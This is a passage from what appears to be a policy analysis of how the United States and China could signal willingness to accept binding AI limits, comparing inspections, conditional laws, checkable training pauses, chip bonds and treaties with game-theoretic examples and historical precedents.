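A single trial inspection would also require a state to give up some secrecy, but its value as a signal depends on who chooses the site. If the host chooses, a state unwilling to accept binding limits can prepare a showcase site.

Suppose instead that the rival chooses, at short notice, from a list of 20 data centres, and that an unwilling state is using two of them for work it wants to hide. One visit has a 10% chance of reaching one of those two, and visits to ten different sites have a 76% chance. A willing state loses a little secrecy each time but has nothing to fear from the choice of site. Agreeing to one visit is therefore weak evidence of willingness, and agreeing to a series is much stronger evidence, although the host could still end the visits at any time.

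Trials can also stop before they reach the sites that matter. In 1992 Russia agreed with the United States and Britain to allow visits to biological sites. Western teams visited non-military sites in Russia in 1993 and 1994, but the process stalled before they could enter the military laboratories.

A recent evaluation of an American company shows how much a host may withhold from outside evaluators. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) reports that Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material.

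Two governments could copy that arrangement by having inspectors report their conclusions and note what they had to leave out. But a government might redact the same pages whether it was protecting trade secrets or hiding a breach, and Beijing would be unlikely to trust an American evaluator's word. The inspectors would have to be people both sides trusted, or officials of the rival state.

Inspections have some support in American politics and industry. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, called for an agreement with China on "basic inspections", according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, much as bank supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee.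 Governments could use such evaluators to practice inspections before any of them admits a rival's inspectors.

### Paying for joint verification tests

American and Chinese engineers could build a small group of AI chips that held nothing secret, fit it with monitoring devices and try to fool the devices. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes up to six overlapping ways of checking a rule on large-scale AI. Those that rely on people, such as protecting whistleblowers, need little preparation. The technical ones need research funding, pilot programmes and experts who try to defeat them before states can trust them.

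*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding a tamper-resistant unit to AI chips that would confirm compliance without revealing what the chips were doing. The unit could also enforce a rule automatically, but it would have to withstand attacks by governments. No usable version exists yet, and Patell and Guest cite an estimate that the technology could take several years to develop.

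Paying for tests of monitoring is the weakest signal of the seven acts. It is a small sunk cost that willing and unwilling states would both pay, since even an unwilling state would like to learn how the monitoring works and where it fails. The rival would see everything in the test but nothing else, and either side could leave the next day.

Testing verification methods could still make later signals stronger, because it shows states whether inspectors are easy to fool. In 1988 Soviet scientists measured an American nuclear explosion in Nevada, and American scientists measured a Soviet one in Kazakhstan. Two years later the governments signed new verification rules, and a treaty limiting the size of underground tests came into force, sixteen years after it was signed. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, similarly recommended in 2026 that the United States use its AI dialogue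 with China to prepare verification measures.

### A law that takes effect if the rival passes its equivalent

Congress could pass limits on American developers that would take effect once China enacted the same limits, and China's legislature could do likewise. Such a law would commit the state in advance to accepting the limits if the other side did. It would impose no burden at first, and a state willing to be bound would want the condition met.

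An unwilling state might pass the law too if it expected its rival to do nothing. Suppose such a state would lose 20 if the limits took effect and gain 4 from looking willing. It will pass the law whenever it puts the chance of a matching law below 20%. The law is therefore a strong signal only when the rival is likely to match it.

In 2009 the European Union legislated to cut its greenhouse gas emissions by 20% by 2020, and offered to cut them by 30% if other developed countries made comparable efforts. It never adopted the 30% target. A government that decides for itself whether the other side's efforts are comparable can always conclude that they are not. A stronger law would leave that decision to a joint panel or the courts.

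If either country wrote limits into its own law, its rival could read the text but would see less of how officials enforced it, especially in China, where the Communist Party can instruct companies privately. Repealing an American law would normally require approval from both houses of Congress and the president, which could take months, while China's leaders could change a law faster.

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a bill to ban superintelligence, which they define as AI that exceeds human cognition across domains or could destroy humanity. Roll Call reports that it would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had issued safety rules. The bill would direct the department to pursue international agreements, but the pause would not depend on China. Casar said that some people, including in the technology industry,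 opposed a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. A law that made the pause conditional on an agreement with China would answer that objection. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests it may be better to start with domestic regulation anyway.

A bill from two legislators is not a signal from the US government. The day before they published it, President Trump told the UN that "whoever wins superintelligence wins".

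### A pause that the rival can check

A government could order a developer to halt a large training run and let the rival confirm it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* examines how to show that known chips are not carrying out large training runs, which it uses as a rough proxy for dangerous development. Ideally, monitors would distinguish training from the everyday use of finished models. If the rival did not trust the monitors, Barnett suggests as a last resort that the state switch off its chips and let the rival's inspectors confirm that the chips have no power. The state would also lose the income from its existing models.

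The time lost by pausing a training run is a sunk cost. A state unwilling to accept limits would lose more from the pause, because it would also fall behind in a race it means to win. This difference shrinks if the run was in trouble anyway, or if researchers can use the time to improve their methods. The rival would see idle chips only at sites it knew about.

A pause is also easy to undo. From 2003 Iran suspended uranium enrichment while it negotiated with European governments, and international inspectors sealed the equipment. In January 2006 Iran broke the seals, but the inspectors reported this immediately, so the rival states at least had warning.

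Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to "signal seriousness to China". Washington would then negotiate an international slowdown, and resume only if talks failed and China seemed determined to race. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), disagrees. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. That danger depends on how long the pause lasts and how soon Washington would notice that China was using it to catch up. A pause of a few weeks would be much less risky than an open-ended one, but it would also be a weaker signal.

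### Assets held as a bond

A state could hand valuable assets to a third party and lose them if it broke its promise. This is a reducible cost, because a state that keeps its word gets the assets back or keeps the use of them.

Suppose a state puts up a bond of 50 and could gain 20 by cheating, which the third party would detect 60% of the time. If the state cheated, it would lose an average of 30 from the bond, more than it would gain. A state willing to keep to the limits would lose the bond only if it were wrongly seized. If the chance of that is 2%, its average loss is 1.

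If the state gets the assets back on a fixed date, it can behave well until then and cheat the next day. Patell and Guest suggest choosing assets the state can use while another country holds them. AI chips are their best candidate. The United States could keep many of its chips in a country over which it had little control and use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke the agreement.

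An aggressive state might use force to take back the chips it had posted as a bond. The host could reduce this risk by being ready to destroy them as soon as it noticed a breach, so that the state would have to attack its rival and the host at once. The United States and China would also find it hard to agree on a host that both trusted and neither could intimidate.

The rival could confirm that the assets were in place, but it would need inspections or intelligence to know whether the state was complying. Undoing the arrangement would require the holder's consent.

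A 1981 agreement is a partial precedent, and it shows that a bond secures only the money a state has already handed over. Under the agreement, $1 billion of Iranian money went into an account at a Dutch bank to pay Americans who won claims against Iran, and Iran promised to top up the account whenever the balance fell below $500 million. The money already in the account went to claimants whether or not Iran agreed, but Iran stopped topping it up in the 1990s.

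### A treaty with notice periods and automatic penalties

The last candidate is itself a binding limit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that Washington and Beijing lead a group of states in capping the size of training runs and restricting research that could make AI dangerous. Members would check compliance by tracking AI chips and how developers used them.

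A treaty of this kind would combine tied hands with the instalment cost of inspections. A willing state would give up some freedom and secrecy and risk a false accusation, while an unwilling one would have to abandon its plans or expect a penalty. The rival would see whatever the inspectors could see. Without inspectors, a cheat could sign the treaty as easily as the Biological Weapons Convention. A notice period of six months or a year would delay a state that withdrew openly but not one that secretly stopped complying.

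Penalties are more credible if nobody has to vote for them after a breach. Patell and Guest point to the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. Any party could notify the UN Security Council of a serious breach, and UN sanctions would return unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member could veto that vote, so Iran's supporters on the Council could not block the sanctions. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned the following month, though Russia and China refused to recognise them.

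Because no outside body could punish the United States or China in this way, each would have to penalise the other, for example by agreeing that tariff cuts would lapse automatically after a finding of breach. The more automatic the penalty, the more damage a false alarm would do. A procedure for stopping the penalty would help an innocent state, but a guilty one could also use it to avoid punishment.

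### How the acts compare

The table ranks the acts by how much more likely a willing state would be to carry them out than an unwilling one. The order is a judgement and assumes a demanding version of each act. For instance, a treaty without inspectors would rank at the bottom, and so would a visit to a site the host chose.

| Act, strongest signal first | Kind of cost | Price to a willing state | Price to an unwilling state | What the rival could see | How fast the state could undo it |
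|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty with inspectors, notice and automatic penalties | Tying hands and instalment | Some freedom and secrecy | Its plans, or the penalty if caught | Whatever inspectors may check | Six months to a year, if openly |
| Large bond held by a third party | Reducible | A small risk of wrongful seizure | Its plans, or the bond if caught | The assets, though not compliance | Only with the holder's consent |
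| Checkable pause of a leading training run | Sunk | Time and income | Time, income and ground in the race | Idle chips at known sites | Within a day |
| Law conditional on the rival's | Tying hands | Little | Heavy if the rival responds, otherwise none | The text and some enforcement | Months in the United States, perhaps less in China |
| Trial inspection of a site the rival chooses | Sunk | A little secrecy | The same, and a chance of exposure | One site | At once, by refusing the next visit |
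| List of large data centres | Sunk and tying hands | Some secrecy | Exposed sites, or a lie that may come out | Listed sites | Never for old sites, but it goes out of date |
| Joint verification tests | Sunk | Money and staff | The same | The test equipment | At once |

The easiest acts are mostly at the bottom, and even a willing state might stop at those.

### When one side expects to win outright

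Patell and Guest give a reason to doubt even costly signals. They consider a case in which the United States is about to gain a decisive lead in AI, and a rival must decide whether to start a war to prevent this. The leading state is either restrained, and would not use its lead to destroy the rival's independence, or aggressive, and would. It can signal restraint before the rival decides.

Suppose the leading state would lose 10 in a war, and peace is worth 0 to it. Exploiting its lead would be worth 40 to an aggressive state and nothing to a restrained one. Suppose also that the rival will hold off from war if the signal convinces it. A restrained state would give up as much as 10 to send a convincing signal, since beyond that it would do better to accept the war. An aggressive state would give up as much as 50, because it would avoid the loss of 10 and also gain 40.

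| Sunk cost of the signal | Restrained state | Aggressive state |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Would pay | Would pay |
| 30 | Would not pay | Would pay |
| 60 | Would not pay | Would not pay |

The restrained state would not pay any price that the aggressive state would refuse. At a price of 30, only the aggressive state would find the signal worthwhile, so a rival that worked this out would not be reassured by a very expensive gesture. Instalment costs also fail to distinguish the two states, because both would owe them however they used the lead.

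A state could instead accept a penalty that applies only if it exploits its rival. If the penalty exceeds 40, even an aggressive state does better to leave its rival alone. Both types of state will then accept the penalty, so the rival still won't know which type it faces. But it no longer needs to know, because neither type has a reason to exploit it.

Patell and Guest find one exception. An aggressive state might fear that its rival would catch up if it left its lead unused. If it feared this more than war, and the penalty were at least 50, it would fight rather than accept the penalty, so accepting it would show restraint.

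The figure of 40 holds only if the penalty is certain. If the state had a 50% chance of escaping it, the penalty would have to exceed 80.

Changes in power make the problem worse. If AI made a state enormously rich, exploiting its lead might then be worth 400, and a penalty of 50 would no longer deter it. Other countries might also no longer be able to impose one. Patell and Guest therefore suggest increasing a bond as the economy grows, or choosing assets that AI cannot make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts.

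A restrained government may also be replaced by an aggressive one. Suppose that the rival would lose 10 from war and 100 from being exploited, and that the penalty is too small to stop an aggressive government. Even if the rival is sure that today's leaders are restrained, it will avoid war only if it puts the chance of an aggressive successor at 10% or less. A country that elects a president every four years cannot easily promise such a low chance. It could make a change of policy harder, for example by requiring the president to consult Congress before a first strike. But the rival might also take rules about new AI weapons as an alarming sign that such weapons were close.

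The paper replies that real rivals are much less certain than the one in the model. They do not know whether a decisive lead is possible, whether the United States is on course for one, or whether it would abuse that lead. Suppose a rival puts these chances at 50%, 50% and 60%. The overall chance of being exploited is then 15%, which means an expected loss of 15. That exceeds the loss of 10 from a war, so war looks worthwhile. If signals cut the last figure from 60% to 30%, the expected loss falls to 7.5 and the rival does not go to war, though it still suspects the United States. The reassurance also does not have to last for ever if the rival expects to catch up.

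### What the model implies for limits

The model describes how a state behaves after winning, whereas a binding limit is meant to stop either side from winning. A state that broke a limit would need months to turn the breach into a decisive lead, and its rival might notice in time to respond.

Reliable detection makes the required penalty smaller. Suppose a state that secretly exceeds a limit has a 20% chance of gaining a lead worth 40, and its rival catches it the other 80% of the time. The breach is then worth 8 on average. A penalty imposed whenever the state is caught would outweigh that gain if it exceeded 10, and losing the agreement would count as part of the penalty. Penalties of this size might be politically possible, but only if detection is reliable.

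The warning about sunk costs still applies when a state only spends money. A state that is unwilling to accept binding limits but expects a large prize will still fund research, host conferences and buy inspection equipment. A pause is different because it reduces the state's lead. Moving chips abroad is also different because the host can take them away. Both acts impose a loss and also reduce what an unwilling state could gain by cheating.

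The problem of changing governments also applies to AI, in almost the same form. A limit on AI would have to outlast several American elections and, eventually, Xi Jinping's rule. This favours treaties, bonds and laws over pledges that depend on whoever is in office.

Patell and Guest examine only American signals and leave two-way commitments to future research. Limits binding both countries could ease one difficulty Patell and Guest describe, because each side could answer a breach by dropping its own restraint. But if both try to reassure each other at once, each also has to worry about moving first.

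### Small steps in turn

In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed that a state start by announcing a series of small concessions and carrying them out on schedule, whether or not its rival had promised anything in return. The state would invite the rival to respond in kind, and would take larger steps if the rival did. It would keep enough strength to defend itself throughout.

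President Kennedy did something similar in June 1963, when he announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. The Soviet press published his speech. Within two weeks the two governments agreed to set up a hotline, and in August they signed a ban on all but underground tests. It is hard to tell how much the gesture contributed, because the Cuban missile crisis had already given both leaders a reason to want an agreement.

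For AI, a state might start with the acts at the bottom of the table, such as joint tests and honest reports through the alert channel. It could then exchange lists of data centres, admit inspectors to a few of them and pause one training run for two weeks. A single step would prove little, but the evidence would grow if the rival kept responding as the steps became more demanding.

An unwilling state could cooperate through a series of reciprocal steps and cheat only at the last one. Suppose there are five steps, each worth 2 to a state if both sides carry it out. A state that lets its rival go first and then does nothing gains 3 but ends the process. At the first step, cheating brings 3 and cooperating to the end brings 10, so even an unwilling state cooperates. At the last step, cheating brings 3 and cooperating brings only 2, so it cheats. Its rival would have learned nothing about its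 willingness from the four successful exchanges. The two states can address this by not saving the largest concession for the end and by leaving the series open, so that neither knows which step is the last.

The first mover should also choose steps whose consequences it could accept if the other side did not respond. Two governments can exchange lists simultaneously, so neither is exposed first. A pause cannot be exchanged that way, but it can be short and renewable, with each extension depending on what the other side has done.

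The steps also need to be fair. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that Beijing will not accept a deal on the pace of AI that leaves it permanently in second place, and that Washington must be ready to use the threat of "throttling" to get a mutual deal. Pressure might well produce an agreement, but it would also make Beijing's consent harder to interpret, because an unwilling state may sign to escape a threat and cheat once the threat has gone. An agreement reached this way would need better inspections and a larger bond than one both sides wanted.

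### Why limits on computing power lose force

Several of these signals rely on chips and data centres because outsiders can count them. But researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. Barnett cites estimates that the amount needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year.

Suppose two states agree never to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, California's legal threshold for a frontier model. The table shows how much computing power it would later take to match a model trained at that limit.

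| Time since the agreement | If the requirement falls threefold a year | If it falls sixtyfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| One year | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁴ |
| Two years | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²² |

As researchers find ways to do the same work with fewer chips, a state that accepts a fixed limit on computing power gives up less each year. An unwilling state could sign, expecting its researchers to soon make the limit irrelevant. A list of large data centres would omit smaller sites that had become capable enough to matter, and a state would care less about chips held abroad if it could do the same work with a tenth as many at home.

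Checks on computing power are already becoming less effective as a way to enforce limits. Kaplan (2026) disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the state of the art, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. In *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called this really bad news for agreements that depend on such checks. Another user replied that "most" models may not include Anthropic's strongest ones. That is a fair correction, but even the strongest models will eventually need fewer than 10²⁶ operations if efficiency keeps improving.

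Developers could limit something closer to a model's ability. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Developers would not cross each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan welcomes shared measures but points out that pretraining loss does not cover the second stage, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A developer could stay within the limit and still make its models much more capable. A rival also cannot measure loss from outside, so inspectors would need access to the model. Governments will be more reluctant to give that access than to provide a count of chips.

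Another remedy is to lower the limit on computing power every year and restrict the research that undermines it, though restrictions on research are hard to check. Barnett mentions tracking leading researchers and interviewing them regularly, and notes that they are few enough that a rival might notice if a government recruited many for a secret project. Watching researchers will work less well as AI systems do more of the research.

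A limit on training compute that tightened automatically would be a stronger signal than a fixed one, because an unwilling state could not count on more efficient training to get around it. The schedule would have to keep up with efficiency gains that nobody can predict well. If the limit fell to a third in a year while the computing power needed to train a given model fell to a sixtieth, a model trained at the new limit could match one that had needed 20 times the original limit a year earlier.

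A promise not to train a dangerous model is more credible than a promise to give one up after training, because a rival can partly check whether the training takes place. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but only a few are needed to run it. The finished model's files also fit on ordinary storage devices, so a state that promised to delete it could not prove that it had destroyed every copy, which makes such a promise close to cheap talk.
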